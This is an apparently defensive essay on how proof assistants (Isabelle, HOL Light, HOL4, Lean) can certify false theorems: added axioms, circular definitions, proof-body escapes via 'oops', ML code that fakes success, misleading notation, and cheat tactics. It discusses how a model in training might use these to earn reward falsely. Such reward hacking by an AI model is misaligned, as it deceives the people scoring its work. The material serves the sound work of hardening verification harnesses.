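- `typedef` introduces a type whose values correspond to the elements of a nonempty set, such as the even numbers.
- `consts` declares a constant without giving it a meaning. The theory can define it later, differently for different types, which is known as overloading.
- `axiomatization` states a proposition that Isabelle accepts without proof.

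Most other commands for new concepts, such as `datatype`, build on `definition` and `typedef`. With `axiomatization`, two lines are enough to prove anything:

```
axiomatization where magic: "False"
lemma target: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5" using magic by simp
```

Isabelle stores `magic` as a theorem. Every statement follows from `False`, so the proof of `target` is a valid inference, and the same proof would work for any other goal. A batch build succeeds even with `quick_and_dirty` off. A less conspicuous theory could assume the target itself, or a false lemma that looks plausible.

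Isabelle provides this command for people setting up a new logic, and an older version of its reference manual advises everyone else to stick to definitions. HOL Light's `new_axiom` does the same job.

### Why `thm_oracles` misses axioms

The command `thm_oracles` prints an empty list for `target` because the kernel tags each use of an oracle but not of an ordinary axiom, as wenzelm (2019) explains in *more documentation on oracles*. wenzelm (2019) introduced the command in *added command 'thm_oracles'*, describing it as showing all oracles in a theorem's derivation, without mentioning axioms. The later source file by Berghofer and Makarius, *Pure/thm_deps.ML*, likewise collects only the oracle entries.

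Lean users can check which axioms a theorem depends on with the command `#print axioms`. In Colboubrani's *Something like `#print dependencies my_theorem`* (2025), the command shows that a basic fact about multiplication depends on one standard axiom. In a 2015 comparison of provers, Makarius judged that HOL4 tracked axioms and oracles most thoroughly and Isabelle "only half-thoroughly".

The closest tool in Isabelle is `print_theory`, which describes a theory rather than a theorem. In a very early version of Isabelle's source code, it lists the theory's "additional axioms" and its oracles. Adding a throwaway axiom would show whether the command lists new axioms in a current release. The harness has to inspect every theory the model wrote and compare the result with a list of expected axioms. It can't reject every new axiom, because Isabelle also treats definitions as axioms that have passed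 extra checks.

### Conservative definitions

Those checks are meant to make definitions conservative. Arthan (2016), in *On Definitions of Constants and Types in HOL*, gives the exact condition. Let *A* be the axioms before the definition and *A*′ the axioms after it. The definition is conservative if, for every statement *φ* that uses only the old vocabulary,

*A*′ ⊢ *φ* implies *A* ⊢ *φ*

After defining `double`, a user can prove `double 3 = 6`, a statement about the new constant. But any theorem that mentions only the old constants was already provable, because the user can replace `double n` with `n + n` throughout its proof. The axiom `magic` fails the condition because it lets a user prove 2 + 2 = 5, which mentions only old constants and was not provable before.

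`False` is also in the old vocabulary, so a conservative definition cannot make a consistent theory inconsistent. Consistency is a weaker property than conservativity. Adding a true but unproved conjecture as an axiom creates no contradiction, but it lets the theory "prove" the conjecture without a real proof. A harness that only tests whether it can derive `False` would not detect this.

Conservativity does not ensure that a new constant means what its author had in mind. Arthan gives the example of two constants that should each be some unspecified number up to 10. A naive definition uses an operator that picks a value with a given property. The operator picks the same value both times, so the constants are provably equal, which nobody intended.

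### A missing type variable in early HOL

The simplest kind of unsound definition has a right side with no fixed value. Suppose a system accepted the definition *c* = *y*, where *y* is a variable. A user could set *y* to 1 and then to 2, proving *c* = 1 and *c* = 2, and therefore 1 = 2.

The original HOL system rejected this, but it overlooked the same mistake with type variables. Arthan's example uses #*X* for the number of elements of a finite set *X*:

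*c* = #{*x* : α | *x* = *x*}

The right side is the number of values of type α. It contains no free term variables, but α can stand for any type. The equation gives *c* = 1 for a one-value type and *c* = 2 for a two-value type.

Roger Jones, of the computer company ICL, and others discovered the problem. Mike Gordon's *HOL 88 Progress Report* of 6 December 1988 described a new rule for HOL88 that a constant's type must include every type variable in its defining term. The example breaks this rule because *c* is a number, so its type doesn't include α. HOL4 inherited the correction, and the developers of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL knew about the problem from the start.

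### Overloaded definitions in Isabelle2005

Isabelle/HOL also has to check overloading, which the logics of HOL4 and HOL Light do not have. Overloading lets one symbol, such as +, stand for a different operation on each type, and type classes depend on this. The talk *Conservative Definitions for HOL with Overloading* gives the example of a constant `size`, which adds the sizes of the two components for a pair and the sizes of the elements for a list.

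Overloaded definitions must not overlap, or one expression could get two values. They must also terminate, meaning that repeatedly replacing constants with their definitions must eventually stop. Kunčar and Popescu recount in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2019) how long it took to enforce these requirements. In 1997 Wenzel showed that overloading was safe in a simplified setting where a constant gets all its definitions at once. Years later, Steven Obua found that Isabelle itself did almost no checking of overloaded definitions.

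Isabelle2005 accepted a constant *c* with these definitions, written here for nonempty lists (*x* # *xs* is the list *xs* with *x* in front):

- For a pair of a list and an element, *c*(*xs*, *x*) = *c*(*x* # *xs*).
- For a list, *c*(*x* # *xs*) = ¬ *c*(*xs*, *x*).

They don't overlap, since a pair is not a list. But for a list with one element they give

*c*[*x*] = ¬ *c*([], *x*) = ¬ *c*[*x*]

Definitions that make a statement equal to its own negation create a contradiction. Obua wrote an extension that used a termination checker on definitions. No program can decide termination for every set of these definitions, so Wenzel built a simpler check that accepts fewer definitions but always reaches an answer. Isabelle has included this check since Isabelle2007.

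### A type that depends on its own size

Wenzel's check followed dependencies from one constant to another, but not through types. Ondřej Kunčar noticed this in 2014, and he and Andrei Popescu published an example the next year. Isabelle2015 and earlier releases accepted these lines, in the syntax of the time:

```
consts c :: 'a
typedef T = "{True, c}" by blast
defs c_bool_def: "(c::bool) ≡ ¬ (∀(x::T) y. x = y)"
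```

The `consts` line declares `c` for every type and gives it no value yet. The `typedef` line uses `c` as a truth value and creates a type `T` with one value for each element of the set {True, c}. Isabelle requires a proof that the set is nonempty, and `blast` finds one easily because `True` is in it. The `defs` line then defines the truth value `c` as "not all values of `T` are equal", or in other words "`T` has more than one value". There are only two cases:

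| Assumed value of `c` | The set {True, c} | Number of values in `T` | Value of `c` by its definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | {True} | 1 | False |
| False | {True, False} | 2 | True |

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Isabelle proves `False`. In September 2015, Ramana Kumar told the Isabelle mailing list that he had shown this to colleagues in Isabelle2015, with no warnings or errors and without adding axioms or using oracles.

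Peter Lammich posted a subtler variant. He kept the type `T` but took *P* to be Fermat's last theorem and defined `c` as "if all values of `T` are equal then *P*, else not *P*". All values of `T` are equal exactly when `c` is true. If `c` is true, it equals *P*, so *P* is true. If `c` is false, it equals "not *P*", so "not *P*" is false and *P* is again true. Isabelle therefore proves *P* in a few lines. Because Fermat's last theorem is true, these definitions introduce no contradiction, and a search for a proof of `False` would find nothing wrong with the file.

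### The repair and the consistency theorem

Kunčar's repair records dependencies for types as well as constants. Each defined constant or type depends on every constant and type on the right side of its definition. Here `T` depends on `c` and `c` depends on `T`, so Isabelle finds a loop and rejects the definition. The code already stored dependencies as a graph and needed little more than a second kind of node. According to the patch's page for *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, building all of Isabelle and the Archive of Formal Proofs showed no measurable slowdown.

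Isabelle2016 was the first release to include the check. In *documentation for "Semantic subtype definitions"*, wenzelm (2015) describes it as an upgrade of `typedef` from a "partially checked" axiomatization to a full definition. Users must now write `typedef (overloaded)` if a type depends on a constant whose definition is still open. Cornelius Diekmann, whose datatype had stopped working, asked whether this option was dangerous. The check still runs with the option on, and Popescu reported that Isabelle2016 rejects the circular example even then.

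Kunčar and Popescu also proved that the repaired rules guarantee consistency, provided that no definitions overlap and the dependencies terminate, including those that pass through types. The usual consistency argument for HOL assigns a set to every type, then a value to every constant. That order fails when a type depends on an overloaded constant. They instead build the meanings of types and constants together, in stages that follow the dependencies, and treat a statement with type variables as shorthand for all its instances. Kunčar and Popescu (2018) later proved conservativity in *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* by showing how to eliminate definitions from any proof.

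These results cover only theories without added axioms. In an example from Popescu, a consistent theory does not require any type to have exactly *N* values, for some number *N*, so one can add the axiom "no type has exactly *N* values" without a contradiction. But if someone later defines a type with *N* values in the ordinary way, the theory becomes inconsistent. A reviewer who approves an axiom as harmless would therefore have to recheck it after every new type definition.

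Some releases also let users switch off the dependency check. The manual for Isabelle2013-2 describes an `(unchecked)` option that disables this check for a single overloaded definition, so the user must avoid malformed definitions. A harness should treat a definition with this option as an added axiom.

### The dispute over the word "soundness"

Isabelle's developers and users argued in 2015, and again in 2016, about whether the circular definition had exposed a soundness bug. Paulson wanted Isabelle to reject such definitions but disliked the term "soundness bug". To him, it meant a bug that turns a valid expression or proof state into something wrong, but here Isabelle had correctly derived results from a definition that made no sense. He found it hard to believe that anyone could write such a definition by accident. Isabelle had allowed cyclic definitions throughout the 1990s, with a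 note in the documentation, and no user's work was affected when the developers tightened the checks.

Makarius added that the manual had always described `typedef` as axiomatic, so Isabelle had behaved as documented. In HOL4 and its relatives, making a definition is a kernel inference, whereas in Isabelle it extends the theory, and Isabelle may or may not check the extension separately.

Popescu replied that users are responsible for making their definitions meaningful, but the logic has to guarantee that they are consistent. That guarantee distinguishes a definition from an arbitrary axiom. Kunčar saw a definition as another inference rule with side conditions, so the system is inconsistent if the rule's result can be used to prove `False`. Tobias Nipkow, another of Isabelle's main developers, wrote that the problem was "not a minor issue with fonts". Ken Kubota called it a flaw in the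 logical kernel.

Burkhart Wolff's project was using Isabelle proofs to seek a security certificate for the operating system PikeOS. The evaluators had heard about the paper, so Wolff had to defend the use of Isabelle at length.

Much of this depends on where one draws the kernel's boundary. Paulson was right that the inference rules had worked, and Kunčar's tests found no such loop in Isabelle's own libraries or the Archive of Formal Proofs. But Popescu's view is more useful for scoring proofs. A reader who sees a definition, and no axiom or oracle, has little reason to suspect it, and the harness rewards a false theorem whatever the fault is called.

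The argument that such problems rarely arise by accident is also weaker for a model in training. In the 2015 discussion, Makarius estimated that people looking for logical problems in Isabelle found one about twice a year, whereas problems in actual applications appeared only every two or three years. Training is more like the deliberate search, and the model need not even look for loops itself. Lammich expected that Sledgehammer would sooner or later find a neat proof that exploited an inconsistency in unrelated definitions, without its user noticing. Paulson answered that Sledgehammer shows which facts it used, so a user can spot an irrelevant one, but that check works only if somebody reads the proof.

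### Proof bodies and whole theories

A model that writes only the body of a fixed proof cannot use any of these routes. According to Isabelle's reference manual, `axiomatization` works only in a global theory context, so it cannot appear inside a proof. `typedef` and `consts` are also theory-level commands.

The harness has to enforce this limit. If it pastes the model's answer below the line `lemma target: "..."`, the answer can abandon that proof with `oops`, add an axiom, and then restate the target under the same name and prove it from the axiom. The build succeeds, a lookup by name returns the right statement, and `thm_oracles` lists no oracles. Only a check for added axioms or forbidden commands would catch this.

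Some tasks require a model to write whole theories, because a long proof often needs auxiliary functions and types. Wolff's project had a similar problem with human authors, and its rules for a "safe subset" of Isabelle banned added axioms and the combination of `consts` and `defs`. A harness can do much the same by allowing `definition`, `fun` and `datatype` and rejecting `axiomatization`. It must also reject program code, since code in a theory can add an axiom without using `axiomatization`. The model also must not redefine the concepts in the target statement.

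### Contradictory assumptions

A theory can also prove nonsense without an added axiom or a bad definition if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a theorem assumes that every natural number is nonzero. Since 0 is a natural number, this implies 0 ≠ 0, and any conclusion follows.

In Isabelle, such an assumption may be some distance from the theorem. A locale is a named context with shared assumptions, which users can state once for many theorems:

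```
locale nonzero =
  assumes nz: "⋀z::nat. z ≠ 0"
begin

lemma wrong: "(2::nat) + 2 = 5"
  using nz[of 0] by simp

end
```

Within the locale, `wrong` looks like an unconditional theorem. Outside the locale, Isabelle adds the locale's assumption, so the theorem states that if every natural number is nonzero, then 2 + 2 = 5. This implication is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it, and nobody can use it to prove 2 + 2 = 5 without first proving the false assumption. The locale is therefore safer than the circular type, which leaves no condition in the theorem's statement. If a model adds such a locale, the harness can catch it by looking up the theorem from outside and comparing its full statement with the intended one.

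The comparison doesn't help if the contradiction is already in the benchmark. Even a model confined to the proof body can then prove the target from the assumptions alone. Its proof is valid for the statement as given and within the rules of the task, but the reward no longer measures what the benchmark was meant to test. Paulson regularly sees human work with this defect. An author verifies some mechanism under a well-definedness condition that no state can satisfy, and supervisors and referees overlook it. Paulson then has to argue with referees who reply that a machine has checked the proof.

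Nipkow pointed out that researchers in model checking, another method of verification, call this the vacuity problem. Kumar suggested a tool that would warn users when their assumptions imply `False`. Sledgehammer can search for a contradiction but cannot rule one out. Benchmark authors can rule one out by proving that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions. For a locale about groups, they could use the integers with addition. For `nonzero`, they would have to prove that 0 ≠ 0, and the attempt would reveal the mistake.

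## Program code inside a theory file

The checks described so far, such as `thm_oracles` and a lookup by name, rely on Isabelle to report its own state correctly. But a theory can contain program code, which runs in the same process as the kernel and can change what Isabelle reports.

### What ML code in a theory can do

A theory can include a small ML program next to a lemma:

```
theory Greeting imports Main begin

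ML ‹writeln ("2 + 2 = " ^ string_of_int (2 + 2))›

lemma swap: "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
  by blast

end
```

When Isabelle reaches the `ML` line, it compiles and runs the program between the brackets, which prints `2 + 2 = 4`. The program prints this line without proving a theorem, but the output appears in the same place as Isabelle's messages about theorems.

Users have good reasons to write such code, which can add proof methods, notation and new commands. Much of Isabelle/HOL consists of it, including `blast` and the packages behind `fun` and `datatype`. The file about lost oracle marks that Ken Kubota posted in 2017 contains a harmless example. Its header declares `check_sorry` as a command, and a short ML program defines what the command does. Isabelle then treats it like a built-in command.

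None of this breaks the LCF approach, since only the kernel can create a `thm`. But the code can add axioms and oracles without the usual commands, and it can change how Isabelle reads and displays formulas. It can also print any text, including text that looks like a report of success, and read and write files. In 2015 Wenzel conceded that Isabelle could do more to isolate users' code from "raw system access".

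A model restricted to writing the body of a proof can still include ML code. The restriction excludes `axiomatization`, but Isabelle's reference manual documents a proof method, `tactic`, that takes ML code as its argument, and a command, `ML_prf`, that runs ML inside a proof.

### Theories from strangers

During the 2015 debate about circular definitions, Tjark Weber described "a more fundamental problem" on the Isabelle mailing list. Isabelle and other proof assistants had been developed among users who typically acted in good faith. Weber wrote that few people outside a small community understood that Isabelle theories "are not actually machine-checked proofs". A theory may contain proofs that Isabelle can check, but if someone claims that a theory proves Fermat's last theorem, no machine can decide whether the claim is true.

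Weber explained the reason in a later message. The only way to check a theory is to have Isabelle process it, which runs any code it contains. Since that code can affect what Isabelle does and displays, a recipient can't trust the behavior they observe, including the absence of errors.

Kubota was less worried in another discussion, writing that an author knows whether a proof uses regular commands or "hacks" in the programming language, and that a reader can easily find such hacks in the text. This argument is reasonable for a short file from a colleague but less convincing for a formalization as long as the 100,000 lines that Claude wrote for Traytel. A theory can also load code from other files. Adams pointed out that even searching OCaml source for a known dangerous function is not enough, because a program can generate new code and load it while it runs.

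Paulson did not dispute Weber's facts. He wrote that people usually check a development by running `isabelle build` and looking at the output, and that every LCF system allows arbitrary code execution, so a proof assistant does not remove the need to trust the person who made the proof. He added that none of the developers were writing software with "the remotest claim to satisfying any sort of security requirement".

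Wenzel saw the wider dispute as mainly a social problem. He thought failures had become so rare in real work that users believed the system was unbreakable and said so to outsiders. He suggested a public collection of odd cases to give users a more realistic idea of what Isabelle can and can't do. Weber wanted a technical remedy and named three candidates: a safe subset of Isabelle, proof terms and Adams's prover HOL Zero. All had drawbacks, but Weber expected satisfactory solutions once people considered the problem important enough.

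### Wenzel's ratings

To get away from the question of whether a prover is simply consistent or inconsistent, Wenzel rated six systems by seven criteria. The scale runs from 0, which he called neither good nor bad, to +++:

| System | Small critical code | ML | Inference kernel | Definitions | Context | Logic | Formalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | +++ | +++ | +++ | 0 | 0 | ++ | 0 |
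| HOL88 | +++ | +++ | +++ | +++ | 0 | ++ | 0 |
| HOL4 | ++ | ++ | +++ | +++ | 0 | +++ | + |
| HOL Light | +++ | + | +++ | +++ | 0 | ++ | + |
| Isabelle/HOL | + | +++ | ++ | + | +++ | + | 0 |
| Coq | + | +++ | ++ | ++ | + | + | + |

"ML" rates the language in which the prover runs and users extend it. "Context" covers whether the system stores its axioms, definitions and tool settings in explicit values, as Isabelle does, or in hidden variables that any code might change. "Formalized" covers whether anyone has formally specified or verified the system. Coq, like Lean, is a prover based on type theory. Isabelle's low rating for definitions reflects the circular-definition error, which its developers had not yet corrected.

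The ML column matters most for code in theories. Wenzel argued that an LCF prover needs a safe language as much as a good kernel, because even a fully verified kernel would give an unreliable system if users could "poke around arbitrarily" in an unsafe environment. HOL4 lost a plus because it runs at the bare prompt of an ML system, where an interrupt or a second thread can disturb modules that expect to run one step at a time. HOL Light got only one plus because OCaml let programs change strings after creating them and let integers overflow without an error. Isabelle got +++ because it manages its own ML compiler and handles threads and interrupts itself.

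Wenzel was rating his own system, though he invited the developers of the others to correct him. The larger limitation is that his ML ratings mostly measure robustness, and a language can be very robust against accidents while still letting hostile code access files. He said Isabelle would have earned a fourth plus if it isolated user code better. Adams replied that the comparison left out HOL Zero, the display of theorems, and the risk that somebody replaces the real kernel or printer with a "trojan horse".

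### Adams's list and HOL Zero

Adams had already listed the weak points of LCF-style provers in the thread that Schmalz started in 2012:

| Part of the prover | Possible weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The kernel's logic | Errors in delicate operations such as substitution; errors in inference rules or in the commands for axioms and definitions |
| The protection of theorems | Back doors, such as loading theorems from disk without their proofs; poor records of definitions and assumptions; code that overwrites important ML values or types; unsafe features of the programming language |
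| The display of theorems | Ambiguous output, for example without types; a printer that users can overwrite or extend |

Bound variables make substitution easy to get wrong. The formula ∃*y*. *y* ≠ *x* means that something differs from *x*, which is true for every number *x*. If a program replaces *x* with *y* without first renaming the bound variable, it gets ∃*y*. *y* ≠ *y*, which is false. According to Adams, most or perhaps all HOL systems have had problems with operations like this at some stage.

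A correct kernel doesn't help if code can get around it. Harrison had proved the consistency of HOL Light's kernel, but Adams wrote that the proof addressed only errors in the logic. He said he could still prove a falsehood in HOL Light in about five lines of ML without leaving a trace in its state. Bernstein (2026) describes HOL Light as a proof checker that "has survived particularly intense audits". Both can be right, since an auditor learns little from even a perfect audit of the kernel file about what other OCaml code in the same session might do.

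Adams wrote HOL Zero to remove as many of these weaknesses as possible. In older versions of OCaml, for example, other code could change a constant's name if the kernel gave out its own copy of that name. HOL Zero therefore copies strings at the 21 places where they pass between the kernel and other code.

HOL Zero also guards against far less likely faults. HOL Light counts the type variables in a new type definition with an ordinary OCaml integer. On a 32-bit system, a definition with 2³⁰ type variables would make the count overflow and produce a wrong theorem. Adams called this "almost impossible to do in practice", but HOL Zero prevents it by using integers of unlimited size, which takes 14 lines of code.

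Adams offered $100 to anyone who found a new weakness related to soundness, and published every known one, including those he had found himself. He admitted that he could do little about some of them as long as users can type ML at the prompt. Wenzel answered that those problems were an accident of the classic HOL design, which HOL Zero follows. Isabelle connects ML to the prover differently, he said, so its developers could easily fix them "if they were of practical relevance", but they had more important things to do.

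*Candle* describes a more thorough solution, a clone of HOL Light that its developers verified in HOL4. Their correctness theorem states that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the whole program down to the machine code, including the prompt where users enter code and the compiler that runs it. This addresses Wenzel's point about a verified kernel in an unsafe environment, because they verified the environment too.

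### When the display misleads

A prover can also derive a correct theorem and display it in a misleading way. Freek Wiedijk, who studied this problem in several provers, named a requirement after the computer scientist Randy Pollack. A prover is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. If *print* turns an internal formula *t* into text and *parse* turns text into a formula, then this should hold for every *t*:

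*parse*(*print*(*t*)) = *t*

Isabelle normally leaves out types when it displays a statement, so pasting the displayed text back in can change its meaning. Suppose a user proves `∃(x::bool) y. x ≠ y`, which says there are two different truth values. Isabelle displays it as `∃x y. x ≠ y`. If the user pastes this text into a new lemma, Isabelle gives the variables an arbitrary type, and the statement is now false, because the type `unit` has only one value. Users can make Isabelle show the types.

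Sledgehammer has to solve this problem whenever it writes an Isar proof, because Isabelle must read the text back. It uses an algorithm that adds type annotations where necessary. Stevens (2026), in *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations*, reported trouble while testing this algorithm with rules that change how Isabelle prints certain formulas. The trouble arose without any attempt to mislead, which suggests how hard it is to ensure that Isabelle can read printed text back when its notation is so flexible.

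Pollack-consistency still allows some misleading displays. Adams imagined a printer that displays `False` as "True" and `True` as "False". If the parser makes the same swap, it reads "True" back as `False`, so the equation holds although the display is wrong. Adams therefore asks for a stronger property, faithfulness, which requires the display to represent the formula correctly.

Ordinary notation is enough to confuse a reader, even without program code:

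```
definition near :: "nat ⇒ nat ⇒ bool"  (infix "≐" 50)
  where "m ≐ n ⟷ m ≤ n + 1 ∧ n ≤ m + 1"
```

lemma "2 + 2 ≐ 5"
  by (simp add: near_def)
```

Here ≐ means "differs by at most 1". The lemma is true because 4 and 5 differ by 1. Someone who sees only the last statement could easily read it as 2 + 2 = 5.

For this reason, a harness should compare the internal formulas of the proved theorem and the target, not their displayed text. It should also read the target statement before it loads anything the model wrote, because otherwise the model's notation can change what the target means. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are the same. With suitable notation, the easier problem could look exactly like the original.

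### Code written by a model in training

Weber's point about good faith becomes more serious when the author is a model in training. A person who hides deceptive code in a theory risks their reputation and usually gains little. A model in training gains reward if the code works, and if it fails, the model gets 0 under a simple scoring rule, the same as for any other failed proof.

The model can also write such code by accident. Isabelle's libraries contain many ML programs, so a model that has read them will sometimes write ML in its own attempts, and that code might change a proof method or hide an error. A false theorem inside the kernel is much harder to create by chance, and for most harnesses it would be unnecessary because misleading output earns the same reward.

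The harness can't rely on authors to disclose their hacks, so Kubota's argument that authors know when they use them doesn't help here. Wenzel's reason for leaving the weaknesses alone doesn't help either, because he judged their practical relevance by the work people did with Isabelle in 2012, and AI agents now write Isabelle proofs too. Paulson's *AI and Isabelle* describes an experimental plugin that lets agents work in the Isabelle editor, with a person or on their own. An agent that can edit a whole theory can write ML in it unless something prevents this.

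Formal proof is much closer to a cheat-proof test than most ways of scoring AI systems, and its gaps seem to come from developers' priorities rather than from any fundamental obstacle. Wenzel's remark that Isabelle's developers could easily close some of them supports this view, as does *Candle*. ACL2, a Lisp-based prover, already makes authors declare a "trust tag" before they use features that could make it unsound. Isabelle, by contrast, does not mark a theorem to show that the theory around it ran program code, and harnesses that run today's version are still exposed to the existing gaps.

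Until then, a harness can list the commands and proof methods that a model may use and reject everything else. This is safer than banning the word `ML`, because many Isabelle commands with other names also accept ML code. The harness should also write the theory's header itself, since a theory has to declare new commands there. The restriction has little effect on ordinary benchmark problems, but it prevents a model from writing its own proof methods, which experts do when they face many similar goals. Developers who want to allow that have to check the finished proof somewhere the model's code cannot reach.

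### AI-assisted searches for prover bugs

People now often use AI to find weaknesses in provers. Most of the recent cases come from Lean, whose users can also put program code into their files. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let such code make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. According to Lean (2026), the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where malicious code already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers did not consider the bug a new line of attack. Much the same is true of ML code in an Isabelle theory, which also runs in the same process as the kernel.

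Later Lean release notes distinguish bugs of this kind from more serious ones, which still let a false proof pass after a user exports it and checks it in another program. The bug behind the false Collatz "disproof" was of the more serious kind.

In September, Weber's example of a dubious proof of Fermat's last theorem came true in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The security company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault was in a low-level function for extracting part of a string and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An audit of the kernel alone would have missed it because the kernel was not at fault, yet the user saw the same check marks as for a real proof.

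None of these searches covered Isabelle or the HOL systems. Tristan Stérin, who used Claude to look for bugs in the kernels of proof assistants, also left Isabelle and HOL Light for later. The lack of similar reports about Isabelle is therefore only weak evidence that it has fewer such faults. Paulson wrote of the Collatz case that "for all I know" someone would discover "a new and monstrous bug" in Isabelle the next day.

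Makarius's notes on the second release candidate for Isabelle2026, dated 27 September 2026, list minor improvements of "kernel integrity" under the heading "ML". The heading suggests better protection of the kernel against other ML code, but the entry is a single line with no explanation and could equally refer to routine tidying. A harness that runs a model's ML code therefore shouldn't rely on such protection.

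## HOL Light and HOL4 in machine-learning experiments

A harness for Isabelle can forbid program code and still accept most proofs, but this is harder for HOL Light and HOL4 because their proofs are themselves programs, written in OCaml and Standard ML respectively. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes HOL Light as a tower of functions with the kernel at the bottom. Each layer calls the functions below it, and any user can add to the tower.

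In July 2026 Paulson recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Both construct recursive functions and data types from a few axioms, so the code for these features lies outside the kernel and cannot cause a contradiction. But both also have documented commands that create a theorem without a proof. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers who applied machine learning to these systems mostly avoided this danger by letting the program choose from existing tactics rather than write its own code.

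### Axioms as shortcuts in HOL Light

HOL Light's `new_axiom` turns any formula into a theorem. The reference manual's entry for it gives the example *x* = 1. A variable in a theorem stands for every value, so this axiom makes all numbers equal to 1. Replacing *x* with 0 gives 0 = 1, which HOL Light reduces to false.

The function `mk_thm` does the same for a conclusion with a list of assumptions. According to HOL Light's *CHEAT_TAC*, the tactic of that name calls `mk_thm` on the current goal and never fails:

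```
let bad = prove(`2 + 2 = 5`, CHEAT_TAC);;
axioms();;
```

The first line stores the false theorem. The second returns the list of axioms, which now has four entries instead of the usual three. HOL Light's *mk_thm* page recommends this call for checking whether anyone has added an axiom.

The list of axioms belongs to the whole session. A HOL Light theorem consists only of assumptions and a conclusion, so `bad` looks like a proved theorem, and so does everything a user derives from it. If a harness checks 100 attempts in one session and finds an extra axiom at the end, there is no record of which attempts depend on it. Starting a new session for each attempt would solve this, but *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) reports that loading HOL Light with its libraries can take up to 20 minutes. It is faster to call `axioms()` after every attempt and discard the session if the list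 has grown.

HOL Light also has a safer function, `mk_fthm`, which adds no axiom. It returns the requested theorem with an extra assumption, `_FALSITY_`, that is equivalent to false. The example in Debian's *mk_fthm.doc* (2012) is

`_FALSITY_` ⊢ 1 = 2

A theorem with a false assumption is true whatever its conclusion. A harness that compares only the conclusion with its target would accept such a theorem, so it also has to check that the theorem has no unexpected assumptions.

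HOL Light uses `mk_fthm` to test tactics. It creates a placeholder theorem for each subgoal, runs the tactic's justification on these placeholders and checks that the result fits the goal. During a search, the machine-learning programs described below treat an empty list of subgoals as a proof. But the kernel creates the theorem only when the justification runs, so a search can miss a faulty tactic.

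### Tags in HOL4

HOL4's `cheat` has the same purpose as Isabelle's `sorry`:

```
Theorem bad:
  2 + 2 = 5
Proof
  cheat
QED
```

Isabelle normally rejects `sorry` in a batch build. In HOL4, `cheat` never fails, according to the documentation entry *cheat*, although the system warns about cheats and skipped proofs, according to KTH's slides for a HOL4 course. A harness that checks only for errors would therefore reward `cheat` for every statement.

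Unlike HOL Light, HOL4 attaches a record to each theorem, which it calls a tag. The manual page HOL4's *mk_oracle_thm* demonstrates this with an oracle named SimonSays. The oracle asserts that every truth value is true, and a user derives `F`, HOL4's symbol for false. With the setting `show_tags` on, HOL4 displays the result like this:

```
[oracles: SimonSays] [axioms: ] [] |- F
```

The last pair of brackets before the theorem is empty because the theorem has no assumptions. The display also has a place for axioms, which Isabelle's `thm_oracles` does not show.

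A harness can't simply reject every tagged theorem, because some tags have harmless causes. The table lists the common tags from KTH's slides, together with the tag that HOL4 adds for `mk_thm`:

| Tag | Where the theorem came from | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `DISK_THM` | HOL4 wrote it to disk and read it again | Allow for library theorems |
| `HolSatLib` | The solver MiniSat | Reject unless the task permits it |
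| `HolSmtLib` | An external SMT solver | Reject unless the task permits it |
| `fast proof` | HOL4 skipped the proof to compile a theory quickly | Reject, and rebuild the library with its proofs |
| `cheat` | Somebody cheated | Reject |
| `MK_THM` | Somebody called `mk_thm` | Reject |

Tags pass to every theorem derived from a tagged one, so a rule that rejects theorems tagged `DISK_THM` would reject many legitimate proofs that use a library. But `mk_oracle_thm` lets its caller choose the tag's name, so a harness that accepts scripts from a model should test whether a script can give its own oracle a permitted name.

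### DeepHOL and its separate proof check

The HOList project at Google Research turned HOL Light into an environment for training theorem provers. Bansal and colleagues fixed one version of HOL Light, its library and the order of the theorems, and modified the prover so that other programs could control it. They then built a prover named DeepHOL, which works as follows:

1. A neural network reads the goal and scores 41 preselected tactics.
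2. It ranks the theorems that come earlier in the library as possible arguments for a tactic.
3. The program sends the goal, a tactic and its arguments to HOL Light, which reports a failure or returns a list of subgoals.
4. The program repeats this for the subgoals until none are left or it reaches a limit.

In each round of training, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 randomly chosen theorems on 1,000 processor cores, and the proofs it found became new training examples. This works much like a reward, because tactics that often lead to accepted proofs appear more often in the training data.

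The best version of DeepHOL proved 38.9% of 3,225 theorems held out of training. Networks that only imitated human proofs proved up to 32.65%, and HOL Light's built-in first-order prover, given no theorems as arguments, proved 6.1%. DeepHOL also proved 752 of 2,000 theorems sampled from Flyspeck.

DeepHOL could not write OCaml code or supply a new formula as an argument, so it could not call `new_axiom` or `mk_thm`. The paper gives the number of tactics but not their names. DeepHOL's score of 38.9% is good evidence that `CHEAT_TAC` was not among them, because it would have closed every goal in one step and training would soon have made the network choose it for every goal.

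The remaining risks were in the program around the tactics. To avoid a long startup, each copy of HOL Light loaded only a minimal core, and DeepHOL registered the other library theorems by sending it their statements. HOL Light presumably accepted these statements without running the proofs, which would explain why it now started in seconds. An error in a registered statement could therefore make a false theorem available to the search.

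The search program also had to track which goals it had proved. When two tactics produced the same subgoal, DeepHOL stored it only once. If one tactic turns *x* = *y* into *y* = *x* and another turns it back, each goal follows from the other, but neither has been proved. DeepHOL's rules handle this correctly because they count a goal as proved only when a tactic leaves no unproved subgoals. But these rules were ordinary program code outside the kernel, and a mistake in them could have produced a circular proof.

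Bansal and colleagues therefore wrote a separate proof checker. It translates a finished proof into OCaml code, which HOL Light then runs through its kernel as it would a human-written proof. The checker removes the need to trust the search or the connection to HOL Light, but it doesn't detect forbidden shortcuts by itself. A proof with `CHEAT_TAC` would run without an error, so someone would still have to inspect the list of axioms. The paper doesn't report how many of DeepHOL's proofs the researchers ran through the checker. If they ran it only after training, a false proof could already have been used as a training example.

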